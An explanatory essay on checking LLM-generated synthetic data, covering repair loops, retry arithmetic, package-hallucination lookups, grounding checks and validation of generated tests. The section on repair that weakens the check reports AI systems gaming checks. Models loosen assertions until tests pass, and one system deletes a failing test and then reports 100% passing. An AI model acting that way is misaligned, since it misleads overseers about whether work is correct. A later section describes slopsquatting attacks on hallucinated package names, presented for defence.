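Filling a missing field with a default value is fabrication by rule, unless the specification fixes that value. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting structured data from images, includes a prompt with rules for required fields that the model cannot extract. The model should use the schema's default if there is one, and otherwise the first permitted value for a field with a fixed set of values, or hash signs for text. For the refund ticket, this would make the sentiment of every untranscribed call "negative", because that value comes first in the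 list. The order number has to match a pattern that excludes hash signs, so it would become something like "A-00000". Hash signs are easy to search for, but the invented "negative" looks the same as a real one. Singh and colleagues argue that, in JSON generally, an invented value is harder to notice than one in free text because its structure is correct.

### Returning the error to the generator

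An error message contains new information, but usually only about what is wrong. *Low-Cost and Comprehensive Non-textual Input Fuzzing with LLM-Synthesized Input Generators* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes G2FUZZ, a system that shows both what returning error messages to a model can fix and what it can destroy. Fuzzing means feeding a program many unusual inputs to make it fail. G2FUZZ asks a language model for Python scripts that produce files with a particular feature, such as an image with a certain kind of compression. It runs each script and, if the script fails, returns the error to the model up to three times. If the script still fails, G2FUZZ starts again with a second script, and gives up if that one fails too.

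The scripts that the model wrote to generate files often called functions that do not exist. Running the scripts exposed these errors at once, and the model could then try to replace the calls. But sometimes the model got a script to run by deleting the code for the requested feature, which made the file valid but useless for its purpose. With GPT-4, 97% of the BMP image files were valid, but in a manual review only half had the feature they were meant to have. For TIFF images, the figures were 94% and 90%. Debugging was only one cause of the missing features, since some of the requested features were rare or did not exist. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

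The same thing can happen to a refund ticket that should test a request on day 31, one day after the limit, for a lamp bought on 31 March. Suppose the generator writes 31 April as the refund date, the validator returns an error because this date does not exist, and the generator changes it to 30 April. The ticket now passes, but 30 April is day 30, when the shop still accepts refunds. If the ticket's expected result is still "reject", the repair has made that result wrong too.

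Studies of generated code suggest that the first one or two rounds of repair bring most of the benefit. In a bachelor's thesis, *How does LLM-based test generation for Java libraries perform*, Nguyen (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write tests for 214 Java classes. Without repair, 43.9% of the test files compiled, compared with 52.8% with one round of repair, 58.4% with two and 57.9% with three. The tests also ran slightly less of the libraries' code with three rounds than with two.

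In a larger run with two rounds, files that still failed to compile most often did so because the compiler could not find a name. The compiler reports that a name is missing, but not which name the model should have used. By contrast, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that models repaired most name errors in short programming exercises. These exercises depend much less on unfamiliar libraries, which may explain the difference. The compile rate also depended on the model. With the same two rounds, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 89% of its test files to compile, compared with 56% for the smaller model.

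The errors that remain after repair tend to be in meaning. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, gave four Qwen2.5 models five attempts to repair faulty programs. On three benchmarks, 79% to 100% of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong result.

### Repair that weakens the check

When the generated record is a test, the model can make it pass by weakening what it checks. *Escaping the Self-Repair Trap* (Li, Yu and Yuan, 2026) gives an example from ChatAssert, an earlier tool that repairs assertions, the lines that state what a test expects. The first version of the assertion required a count of connections to equal 1. After a failure, the model required only that the count be above 0. After another failure, it required only that the object holding the connections exist, without checking the count.

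On 500 Java tests with GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert raised the share of tests that passed from 61.4% with a single prompt to 73.2%. The strictness of the assertions was measured by planting small faults in the code and counting how many each test caught, relative to the assertion a person had written. On 183 tests that passed with every method, this score fell from 91.7% with the single prompt to 86.3% with ChatAssert.

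ChatAssert still caught more faults than the single prompt (61.6% against 54.6%) across all the tests that could be scored this way, including those that failed to run, because more of its tests worked. The two methods differ in more than repair, but the assertions that ChatAssert got to pass only in later rounds were weaker, which suggests that repair contributed to the weakness. Li and colleagues' own method, which gives the model values from the running program before it writes the assertion, did better on both measures.

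*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Hyukjoo Lee, 2026) reports the same problem in an automated system that tests a company's web application. Of ten groups of tests, seven ended with every remaining test passing. In one of the seven, the system replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that accepts almost any value. In another, it deleted the failing test and then reported that 100% of tests passed. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

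A test may also fail because the program has a bug. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) describes a tool that by default treats a failure as an error in the test and revises the test until it passes or the attempts run out, which can remove the evidence of such a bug.

### Retrying until a record passes

Regenerating a rejected record avoids patching it, but selects for whatever the validator accepts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a generator's attempts are correct, 30% are fabricated but well formed, and 60% are refusals that break the schema. The validator rejects the refusals and accepts the rest, so 75% of the accepted records are fabricated.

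Now suppose that the dataset needs 1,000 records and the pipeline retries each one until it passes or reaches a limit.

| Maximum attempts per record | Correct | Fabricated | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 600 |
| 2 | 160 | 480 | 360 |
| 3 | 196 | 588 | 216 |

The fabricated share of the accepted records is 75% in every row. Retrying fills the gaps without making the records any more reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes this point about checks that accept some wrong answers, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and *s* the chance that it is accepted at all. After at most *N* independent attempts, the chance of having a correct record is

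(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The second factor is the chance that at least one attempt passes. It approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the whole expression approaches *a*/*s*, the share of accepted records that are correct. Here that share is 0.1/0.4, or 25%, and more retries cannot raise it.

The table assumes that every record is equally difficult. If some sources contain the answer and others don't, retrying increases the share of accepted records that are fabricated. Suppose 500 sources contain the answer and always produce a correct record. Another 500 don't contain it, and on each attempt the generator fabricates a record 30% of the time and refuses 70% of the time. With one attempt per source, the dataset has 500 correct and 150 fabricated records, so 23% are fabricated. With up to ten attempts, all the retries go to sources without the answer, and the dataset has 500 correct and about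 486 fabricated records, so 49% are fabricated.

The same arithmetic applies to models that usually refuse. Opus fabricated in 13% of its trials on the posts when fields were required. If a pipeline rejected every refusal and made up to ten independent attempts per post, it would end up with a fabricated record for about 75% of the posts. In practice, attempts on the same post are probably not independent, which would lower the figure. A pipeline that accepts a refusal as a valid result and stops avoids the problem.

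Retrying makes more sense when a correct answer exists and the generator sometimes produces it. Adnan and Kuhn recommend generating a new attempt rather than debugging in detail, unless a test exposes the failure and the cause is a small coding mistake.

### Keeping repair visible

A finished dataset doesn't show which records needed repair, so the pipeline has to log it. The log should keep the raw output of every attempt, the number of attempts, the error messages, and the old and new value of each changed field. For the ticket with the impossible date, an entry could look like this:

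```json
{
  "ticket": 212,
  "attempts": 2,
  "raw_outputs": ["attempt-1.txt", "attempt-2.txt"],
  "errors": ["refund_date: 2026-04-31 does not exist"],
  "changed_fields": {"refund_date": ["2026-04-31", "2026-04-30"]},
  "repair": "error returned to generator"
}
```

A reviewer can see from this entry that the repair moved the refund to the wrong side of the limit. The raw outputs also preserve refusals, which may be the only sign that a source had no answer.

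*LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) recommends recording whether a repair to a generated test changed its syntax, setup, inputs or expected behaviour. Adding a missing import needs little review, but a new expected result needs evidence that it is right. Hyukjoo Lee proposes that a person review any repair that changes an assertion or reduces the number of tests.

The number of attempts each record took can help a team decide which records to read. If tickets that passed on the fifth attempt contain more fabrications than those that passed on the first, the team can lower the limit on attempts and accept that some records will be missing.

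## Can a lookup show that a name or a fact was invented?

To check whether a shop sells the "Halden desk lamp Pro" named in a ticket, a validator has to look the name up outside the ticket, such as in the shop's catalogue, a public registry, or the document that the record describes.

If a name is missing from a list, the generator may have invented it, but a lookup can show this only if the list is complete and current. For example, a catalogue exported last month won't include a lamp that went on sale last week. If the name is on the list, the thing exists, but it may be the wrong thing. Suppose a ticket combines order A-10482 with a "Norby shelf", but the customer on that order bought a desk lamp. Both lookups succeed because the order and the shelf are both in the database. To catch the error, the validator has to compare the product on the order with the product on the ticket.

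Scientific references have the same problem. *AI in conjunctivitis research*, a study of references written by ChatGPT and DeepSeek, describes searching for each title in PubMed, a medical literature database, then in Google Scholar if it wasn't there. PubMed doesn't cover everything, so the second search keeps some real papers from being flagged as invented. But finding the title doesn't show that the paper supports the claim it's cited for.

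### Invented software packages

The best-studied case is software packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. Python's main registry is PyPI and JavaScript's is npm. Models that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. A program can query both registries, so an invented package name ought to be one of the easiest fabrications to detect.

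Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of package references from commercial models and 21.7% from open models were invented. In April 2026, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The share of package references that were invented ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, so the gap between open and commercial models had closed. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the 2024 study, had already reached 3.59%. None of the five newer models is among today's strongest, and Churilov didn't test agents that can search a registry while they write.

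The models' ranking depends on whether one counts mentions or answers. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented mentions but the lowest share of answers with at least one invented package (2.2%, compared with 3.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro). It refused almost a third of the prompts, and refusals contain no package names.

### How Churilov corrected the lookup

These rates come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, published in November 2026. Earlier versions gave 4.6% to 6.1% for the same answers. The difference comes almost entirely from changes to the check.

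The earlier versions looked names up in package lists from 2025, so they counted a package as invented if it appeared after the list was made but before the experiment. The new version queries the live registries.

The largest correction concerns import names. The import statement that loads a Python package can use a different name from the one in the registry. For example, a program that extracts tables from PDF files may correctly contain `import tabula`, although the package is called `tabula-py`. Churilov now accepts a name that occurs only in import statements if a published mapping links it to an existing package. If the model's output also includes an instruction to install that name, Churilov still treats it as suspect, because the installer fetches whatever package has exactly that name.

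Churilov also removed names that no registry would accept, such as those containing spaces. He then checked each remaining name using two independent methods per registry, and repeated both checks at least 12 hours later. A name counts as absent only if all four checks agree. If the methods disagree or a server returns an error, the result is "unknown", so that a brief outage doesn't cause a real package to be counted as invented.

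Finally, Churilov compared each existing package's creation date with when the model wrote the name. The live checks of 2,464 names gave the following results.

| Result | Names | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2,257 | Invented |
| Present, but created after the answer | 25 | Invented, and registered later |
| Present, and created before the answer | 161 | False alarm of the earlier check |
| Unclear | 21 | Unknown |

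For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrected check reduced the number of mentions flagged as invented from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 that were dropped, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 belonged to packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry accepts. Most of the rest were unknown. If the corrected check is right, about a fifth of the earlier check's flags on this model were wrong, a precision of about 79%. Its false alarm rate was only about 1%, since Haiku mentioned packages roughly 30,000 times, but invented names are so rare that false alarms still made up a large share of the flags.

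Churilov also revised his count of the names that all five models invent, from 127 to 104. In his stored data, the old list actually has 139 names, and 26 of those came only from correct import statements. A name that five models from four companies all produce may be a shared hallucination, or it may be a correct name that the validator wrongly rejected.

Some false alarms probably remain. The mapping covers about 1,157 common import names, so a correct but unusual import can still count as invented.

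A lookup in PyPI can also wrongly flag modules that come with Python, such as `os`, `math` and `json`, because they need no installation. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that this mistake had inflated Python hallucination rates by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the mistake in his own earlier results and found no cases, so its effect depends on how a team extracts and filters the names.

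### Real names that are wrong

A user who follows the import statement and installs `tabula` gets a real package, but the wrong one. Schipper (2026) points out in *Slopsquatting* that `tabula` formats plain-text tables, has nothing to do with PDF files, and was last released in 2012. When he searched PyPI for four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, he found all four.

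Large registries make this error harder to detect. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.4 million packages in JavaScript's npm registry and 170,000 in Rust's registry as of January 2025, so a made-up JavaScript name is more likely to match an existing package by chance. The paper suggests this as one possible reason why models seemed to invent fewer packages in JavaScript than in Rust. If so, JavaScript scored better partly because the lookup missed some errors. Near misses are common. Of Churilov's 104 shared names, 54 are a single character away from the name of a registered package.

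A package name can also be real but belong to the wrong registry. *PackMonitor* (2026) counts a package as hallucinated if it belongs to another language's ecosystem, an error that a lookup across all registries would miss. The system checks package names during generation, so, as with an enforced schema, every name passes a later lookup, even if it is the wrong package.

Djire and colleagues measured whether the named packages are useful by comparing them with a reference set for each task. The set contains the package the task was written around and the packages with the most similar descriptions. A model scores higher for naming packages from this set and lower for naming others. A model that recommended the same popular package for every task would invent nothing but score close to zero. Similar descriptions are only a rough guide to whether a package does the job.

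### When an invented name becomes real

Anyone can register an unused package name, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads. Security researchers call it "slopsquatting" when someone registers a name that language models tend to invent and puts malicious code behind it. The lookup then succeeds even though the model's answer is still wrong, and a program that trusts the lookup may install the malicious code.

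This has happened, though rarely. The 25 late registrations in the table are about 1% of the names that Churilov's five models invented, over roughly six months. At least one carried malware, which npm has since removed. Churilov didn't inspect most of the others, and some may be harmless, since researchers also reserve such names to keep attackers out. Krishna and colleagues mention a placeholder in Ruby's registry whose creator scolds users in the description for not checking whether ChatGPT had named a real package.

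Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake from April to November 2026. Someone registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, again about 1% of each group. The comparison could have detected only a large effect, so it doesn't show that publishing such lists is safe.

Thirteen of the npm names the models suggested belonged to placeholders with which npm had replaced malware before the experiment began. These names pass an existence check too.

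Comparing dates removes much of the problem. A pipeline can store the time at which it generated each record and flag any package created later as suspect. Krishna and colleagues use an earlier cutoff: they count a package as hallucinated if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, because the training data couldn't have included it. That rule is stricter than Churilov's, and it suits a model that relies on its training data better than one that can search the web. Neither rule catches names that someone registered before the cutoff.

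When a lookup wrongly passes an invented name, the error can also enter training. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) retrain models to stop inventing packages, using the registry to label each name as valid or hallucinated, and report an 88% reduction. If someone has registered an invented name, it is labelled valid and the training reinforces it. They also warn that web addresses and other identifiers for outside resources carry a similar risk. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025), a study of commands for installing Go packages, found that more than half of the GitHub addresses the models wrote were invented. The models had learned that Go packages are often on GitHub, but made up the rest of the address.

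### Checking a record against its source

When a generator writes a record from a document, the document itself is the reference. A grounding check splits the record into separate claims and asks of each whether the source supports it. CuratorKIT, an open-source library that Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe, does this in three steps:

1. When the generator writes a question and answer from a passage, the library stores the passage with the record.
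2. A language model acting as judge reads the answer and the stored passage. It lists the supported and unsupported claims and gives a grounding score from 0 to 1.
3. The library rejects records whose score is below a threshold, 0.7 by default, and keeps the score and the judge's complaints in a log.

Suppose a customer says on a phone call that her lamp's switch broke after a week and that she wants her money back. The generated summary reports this correctly but adds that she had already tried a new bulb, which she never said. Three of its four claims are supported, so if the judge's score were the share of supported claims, the summary would score 0.75 and pass despite the invention. A longer summary could contain more inventions at the same score. For facts that matter, it is safer to reject any record with an unsupported claim.

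Storing the passage matters because a pipeline without it must search for a similar one later and may find the wrong one. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares stored passages with ones found by search, using 3,507 answers from a dialogue benchmark. Stored passages gave slightly better results with the two larger judges and slightly worse results with the smallest.

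Even with the stored passage and the largest judge, only 64% of the faithful answers passed, and 41% of the answers that passed were unfaithful. The 41% depends heavily on the benchmark, in which fewer than a third of the answers are faithful, judging by the paper's other results. In a dataset with fewer unfaithful answers to begin with, they would make up a smaller share of what passed the same check.

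The study also planted faults in about a fifth of the records that three Qwen3 generators wrote from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. The table shows how many the pipeline caught with the grounding check and a second filter for general quality. The ranges cover two judges and, in the last column, two generators.

| Planted fault | Caught, smallest generator (1.7 billion parameters) | Caught, larger generators (4 and 8 billion) |
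|---|---|---|
| Answer contradicts the passage | 20–30% | 82–90% |
| Answer relies on the model's memory instead of the passage | 17–34% | 48–78% |
| Subject area doesn't match | 27–37% | 82–88% |
| Question is poor | 24–26% | 28–42% |

The low figures for the smallest generator are odd, since a blatant contradiction should be just as visible whichever model writes it. Perhaps the small model often failed to insert the intended fault, so some records labelled faulty were fine. The low figures for poor questions are easier to explain, because an answer can follow the passage exactly even when nobody would ask the question.

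A grounding check tests whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. El Emam describes a travel guide that lists Canada's biggest cities but doesn't name the capital. A summary that calls Ottawa the capital is true but unsupported, so it should fail the check. If the guide had wrongly called Montreal the capital, a summary repeating the mistake would pass. Whether to discard the Ottawa summary depends on its use. If readers must answer a question from the passage alone, the added fact is a fault even though it is correct.

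### When there is no source

Many synthetic records have no source. If the shop asks for a fictional complaint, there is no phone call to compare it with. CuratorKIT's repair step for ungrounded answers skips such records because it has no passage to regenerate them from.

Parts of a fictional record may still refer to real things. The shop can look up the product and the order, and if the complaint gives the lamp's wattage, the shop can compare it with the data sheet. Checking a claim about the wider world, such as the date of a public holiday, requires an outside reference on that subject. No lookup can confirm the broken switch or the customer's annoyance, so the only checks left for these are whether the ticket is consistent with itself and fits the specification.

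The shop can also set up a source to check against before generation starts. A program picks an order from the test database and puts its number, product and purchase date into the prompt, and the model writes only the complaint. The validator then compares the ticket's fields with those values. This catches a real product listed on the wrong order, which a catalogue search would miss.

### Looking for synthetic patients in a population

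A lookup can also check against a whole population of real records. El Emam's study of synthetic health data used twelve large datasets as populations, including hospital discharges and a birth registry. Its generators were not language models, so its rates don't measure how often a language model invents patients, but they do show what a lookup measures when the reference is a population.

Each generator learned from 10,000 real records and produced new ones. A program then grouped numerical values into ranges and searched the full dataset for each synthetic record. A synthetic record counted as hallucinated if no real record matched it in every column.

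The result depends heavily on the number of columns. Ten yes-or-no columns allow 1,024 combinations, and a population of a million may well contain nearly all of them. Forty such columns allow about a trillion, so most combinations can't occur in any real population. Across 6,354 versions of the datasets, each with a different set of columns, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 100%, and it rose with the number of columns and the number of possible values.

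The median was 99.1% in the full paper. *The Impact of Hallucinations in Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, gave 89.6%. El Emam notes that the ranges chosen for numerical values can change which records count as hallucinated, so neither median depends only on the generators.

The rate of hallucinated records had little or no effect on prediction. The drop of 0.0002 reported earlier is per percentage point of hallucinated records, so going from none to all would mean a drop of about 0.02. Synthetic data did lead to worse predictions than real data. For one of the two kinds of prediction model, the median loss was between 0.016 and 0.187, depending on the dataset. But data with more hallucinated records was mostly no worse than data with fewer. Only about a fifth of the trained generators came from datasets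 where the rate varied enough for this comparison.

El Emam's explanation is that many mismatches involve columns that have little to do with the outcome, or values too rare to affect a prediction much. He warns that mismatches could matter more in other uses, such as a clinical trial that compares treated patients with synthetic ones.

The definition measures whether a combination of values is new to one dataset. A real patient who arrives at the hospital a year later would probably count as hallucinated, and if a clerical error recorded a woman as having prostate cancer, a matching synthetic record would count as real. Simple rules against impossible combinations catch records like the second more directly, and El Emam recommends them because clinicians may lose trust in data with obvious errors. A low hallucination rate is not always good either, because a generator that copied its training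 records exactly would have a rate of zero but would disclose the patients' data.

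## Can running a generated test show that it is valid?

When the generated record is a software test, a computer can run it. Suppose the generator writes this test for the shop's refund system, about a lamp bought on 2 March:

```python
def test_refund_on_day_31():
    ticket = make_ticket(purchase_date="2026-03-02",
                         refund_date="2026-04-02")
    assert decide_refund(ticket) == "reject"
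```

Running the test fully answers only the first of three questions about it.

| Question | In this test | What running it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the test compile and run? | Do `make_ticket` and `decide_refund` exist and take these arguments? | The answer |
| Does the specification permit the input? | Can a ticket have these dates? | Little, since many programs accept forbidden inputs |
| Is the expected output correct? | Should the shop refuse a refund on day 31? | Only whether the program gives the same output |

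If a generated test fails, the refund system may have a bug or the test may be wrong, and a wrong test can still pass if the refund system is wrong in the same way.

### Does the test compile and run?

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, such as a function or a class. In *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B write test files for 690 Java classes. Java code has to compile before it can run, and few of the files compiled.

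| Stage | Test files | Share of all files |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 216,300 | 100% |
| Contain code | 190,619 | 88.1% |
| Parse as Java | 171,187 | 79.1% |
| Compile | 20,530 | 9.5% |

Between 68% and 86% of the compile errors, depending on the model and the set of projects, occurred because the test used a name that the compiler couldn't find. Many of these names were made up, but others may have been real and only missing an import, because Ouédraogo and colleagues didn't add missing imports or make any other repairs. A single unknown name stops the whole file from compiling, including any good tests in it.

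Of the files that parsed, about 21% of GPT-3.5's and 4% of Mistral 7B's compiled. Both models are several generations old, and they had to test an entire class in one go. The newer small model in Nguyen's thesis produced a larger share of files that compiled. EvoSuite, a conventional tool that searches for tests without a language model, still did far better in Ouédraogo and colleagues' comparison, where 98.7% of its files compiled. Invented calls also caused failures in G2FUZZ's scripts for fuzzing.

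Python does not check every name before a program runs, so a call to an invented method causes an error only when the program reaches that line. A test can therefore pass with an invented call in a branch that never runs.

Compile failures used to be the main reason generated tests missed bugs. In *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024), 87% of the known bugs could not be detected because no test class for them compiled. When tests ran but missed a bug, 75% of the time it was because they lacked the specific inputs that trigger it.

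### Is the expected output correct?

Programming contests are a good place to study the other two questions because each task has a written specification with exact input limits, and people have submitted many programs for it, some accepted by the contest's judge and some rejected. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues had two models write tests for 394 such tasks. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with a little extra training, and Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode off. Given a task and up to three public examples, each model wrote up to three tests, each with an input and an expected output.

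Liang and colleagues then used differential testing, which runs the same input through several programs that should behave alike and compares their outputs. They ran the inputs through three to ten accepted programs per task. Where all the programs agreed, they treated the shared output as the right answer. The table shows how often the model's expected output matched it.

| Tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
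|---|---|---|
| 142 tasks used while developing the method | 44.16% | 58.90% |
| 114 external tasks | 27.79% | 50.12% |

These rates exclude every input on which the accepted programs disagreed or crashed. On the external tasks, the panel confirmed every test in only 2.53% and 5.07% of the models' answers.

To write a test's expected output, a model has to solve the task for the test's input without running any code. Both models are small, and today's strongest models would probably do much better. But their expected outputs would still need to be checked, since a wrong one looks just like a right one.

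### What happens when one program supplies the answers

A common shortcut is to discard the model's expected output, run one accepted program on the input and record what it prints. This corrects wrong outputs for valid inputs, but it also records expected outputs for invalid ones.

Consider a task in which a program reads a number n from 1 to 100, then n whole numbers, and prints their average rounded down. Two people submit correct programs, which differ only in the last line:

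```python
# Program A
print(sum(xs) // n if n > 0 else 0)

# Program B
print(sum(xs) // n)
```

A generator now writes a test with n = 0 and no numbers. The task forbids this input, so it doesn't matter what a program does with it. Program A prints 0, and program B crashes because it divides by zero. If the pipeline uses A as its reference, the expected output is 0, and the test gives these results:

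| Program | Correct on permitted inputs? | With n = 0 | Verdict of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the reference | Yes | Prints 0 | Pass |
| B | Yes | Crashes | Bug found |
| C, which rounds up instead of down | No | Crashes | Bug found |
| D, which leaves out the last number | No | Prints 0 | Pass |

B is correct, but it crashes on the test's input, so the test wrongly marks it as faulty. The test also catches C, which is faulty, but C's crash has nothing to do with its rounding mistake. If the pipeline scores tests only by how many faulty programs they catch, it never runs B, and the test gets credit for catching C. If the pipeline had used B as its reference, B would have crashed and the pipeline would have dropped the input.

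The shop's specification defines how the system must handle a late refund request, but the contest task doesn't define what a program should do when n = 0.

### How much a single reference inflates the results

Liang and colleagues measured how checking tests against more accepted programs affects the score of a method that tries to improve tests automatically. The method starts with the model's three inputs, adds six mutations, which are small automatic changes to an input, and keeps up to three inputs that together catch the most faulty programs. They first scored the chosen tests by counting how many other faulty programs the tests caught, with one accepted program as the reference. Then they ran the remaining accepted programs on the same tests and removed every test on which a program crashed or disagreed.

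The table shows how many percentage points the mutations added to the share of faulty programs caught.

| Tasks and model | Gain with one reference | Gain after the panel's check | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development, Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 | 10.60 |
| Development, Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 | 14.85 |
| External, Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 | 9.46 |
| External, Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 | 10.39 |

Nearly all of the apparent improvement came from tests that the panel rejected. Mutations easily push a number past its limit, and a selection step that rewards failures favours inputs that crash programs. Training a model on such tests would reward it for writing invalid inputs.

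Checking tests against a single reference also made it harder to see which method of generating them was better. Calling the model two more times produces as many candidate inputs as the six mutations. After the panel's check, the tests from the extra calls caught 6.01 to 18.83 points more faulty programs than the mutated tests did. With one reference, mutation had looked slightly better for Qwen3.5.

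Liang and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell a model how its tests performed. In two further rounds, they showed the models labels for the faulty programs that each earlier input had caught. On the external tasks, the share of faulty programs caught was 6.1 points lower for Qwen2.5 and 2.7 points higher for Qwen3.5 than when the models were simply called again. Placebo feedback, which was equally detailed but linked inputs to faulty programs at random, produced almost the same changes (−6.2 and +3.2 points), so the changes came mostly from the extra rounds and the longer prompts.

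On the last 138 tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5 and 0.3 for Qwen3.5. The Qwen2.5 difference disappeared when the comparison used equal numbers of usable inputs. This experiment does not establish whether accurate feedback itself has a small benefit.

### Does disagreement prove that an input is invalid?

Accepted programs can also disagree on a valid input, for example because one of them has a bug that the contest's judge missed. Two doctoral students in software engineering therefore read 300 of the 1,110 inputs that the panel had rejected. They saw the task, its examples and the input, but not which method had produced the input or how any program had handled it. When the results are weighted to represent all 1,110 inputs, the students agreed that 94.41% were invalid and 3.60% were valid, and they disagreed about the rest.

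Both students judged 18 of the inputs in the sample to be valid. The outputs they worked out by hand supported the reference program in 13 of those cases and another accepted program in one. The other four had no clear result. The panel had therefore thrown away at least 13 good tests.

The 94% applies mainly to mutated inputs, because about four-fifths of the sample came from methods that use mutation. Among 50 rejected inputs from repeated calls to the model, the weighted share that both students judged valid was 28%. That figure is rough, but it suggests that disagreement is weaker evidence against an input that a model wrote directly. The students read only inputs that the panel had rejected, so their judgements don't show how many invalid inputs it accepted. For example, if every accepted program for the averaging task printed 0 for n = 0, the panel would accept that input.

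### Writing the input rules as code

The direct remedy is to check the input before running any program on it. For the averaging task, a few lines are enough:

```python
def is_valid(text):
    values = [int(v) for v in text.split()]
    n, xs = values[0], values[1:]
    return 1 <= n <= 100 and len(xs) == n
```

This validator rejects n = 0 whatever the accepted programs do with it. It also catches inputs that announce 50 numbers and contain 49.

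*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a validator for tests of a task about a tree, a network in which exactly one path connects any two points. The validator checks the number of points and rejects connections from a point to itself, duplicate connections, loops and disconnected parts. It flagged two tests, one of which contained a 0 where the smallest permitted value was 1.

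A language model can write these validators. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) includes a prompt for generating one from the task description, as a program that prints "YES" or "NO" for any input. But the model can get the rules wrong. A validator that allows n = 0 accepts the bad test, and one that requires n to be less than 100 rejects n = 100, which is one of the most useful inputs because mistakes often occur at the limits.

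*CodeHacker* (2026) checks a validator for both errors before relying on it. A model writes invalid inputs that the validator should reject, such as a number above the limit, and valid inputs that it should accept. If the validator gets one wrong, the model corrects the validator. The examples in the task description are also good trial inputs because the task's author vouches for them, but they rarely sit at the limits.

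Trial inputs from a model are less independent, because a model that reads "at most 100" as "less than 100" may make the same mistake in both the validator and the trial inputs. *Solvita* (2026) uses separate prompts for the input generator, the validator, the solver and the solution checker. This makes a coding mistake in one program less likely to spread to the others, but all four could still contain the same misreading of an ambiguous sentence.

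Some rules are also impractical to check. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, describe a pipeline whose prompt lets the model skip a rule if checking it would take too long or make the code too complicated. One example in the prompt is a list of sums that must come from some ordering of the numbers 1 to n. The validator would have to solve the task itself to confirm that such an ordering exists. Instead, it checks only the length of the list and the range of n, so it would accept a list that no ordering could produce.

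### Having the model write a program that makes the inputs

HARDTESTGEN, which produced a dataset called HardTests, also changes how inputs arise. Besides writing some inputs directly, the model (GPT-4o) writes programs that generate them. For the averaging task, such a program might be:

```python
import random

def make_input():
    n = random.randint(1, 100)
    xs = [random.randint(-1000, 1000) for _ in range(n)]
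    return f"{n}\n" + " ".join(map(str, xs))
```

This program can't produce n = 0, and it always supplies exactly n numbers, whereas a model writing a long list directly can easily miscount. A wrong range may affect every input, but a person can find the mistake by reading one line instead of hundreds of inputs.

Valid inputs are harder to generate for other tasks. One of the prompt's examples requires a set of sticks that can't form a polygon, which means the longest stick must be at least as long as all the others combined. Random lengths almost never meet this condition, so the program chooses the longest stick first and then divides a total no greater than its length among the rest. Every input built this way is valid, so no later step has to search for valid ones.

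He and colleagues use three kinds of generating program:

- For most tasks, a program draws random inputs within the limits, and the pipeline runs it 20 times.
- For tasks with a few possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", there is a separate program for each answer. Otherwise nearly every random input might lead to "no", and a program that always prints "no" would pass.
- A further set of programs aims at likely mistakes, such as forgotten special cases and methods that are too slow for large inputs.

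The third kind matters because random inputs rarely include a boundary value. In the averaging task, 20 random runs have only an 18% chance of including n = 1.

The pipeline then runs a model-written validator on all the inputs, followed by up to eight human-written programs. It accepts the outputs if two of these programs agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Of 32,500 tasks, 81.9% got usable tests. For 6.6%, all the supposedly correct programs were wrong, and for 3.7% the pipeline produced no valid input.

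He and colleagues say that inputs from generating programs are valid more often than inputs the model writes directly, but their main results don't measure this. They used the tests to judge solutions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. With only the directly written inputs, 42% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 79% with all inputs, because the larger and trickier inputs caught more wrong solutions. Invalid inputs make correct programs fail, so they would lower the share of correct solutions that pass. That share was about 92% in both cases. But the validator had already filtered both sets, so the comparison can't show which way of writing inputs produced fewer invalid ones before filtering.

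### The limits of agreement among programs

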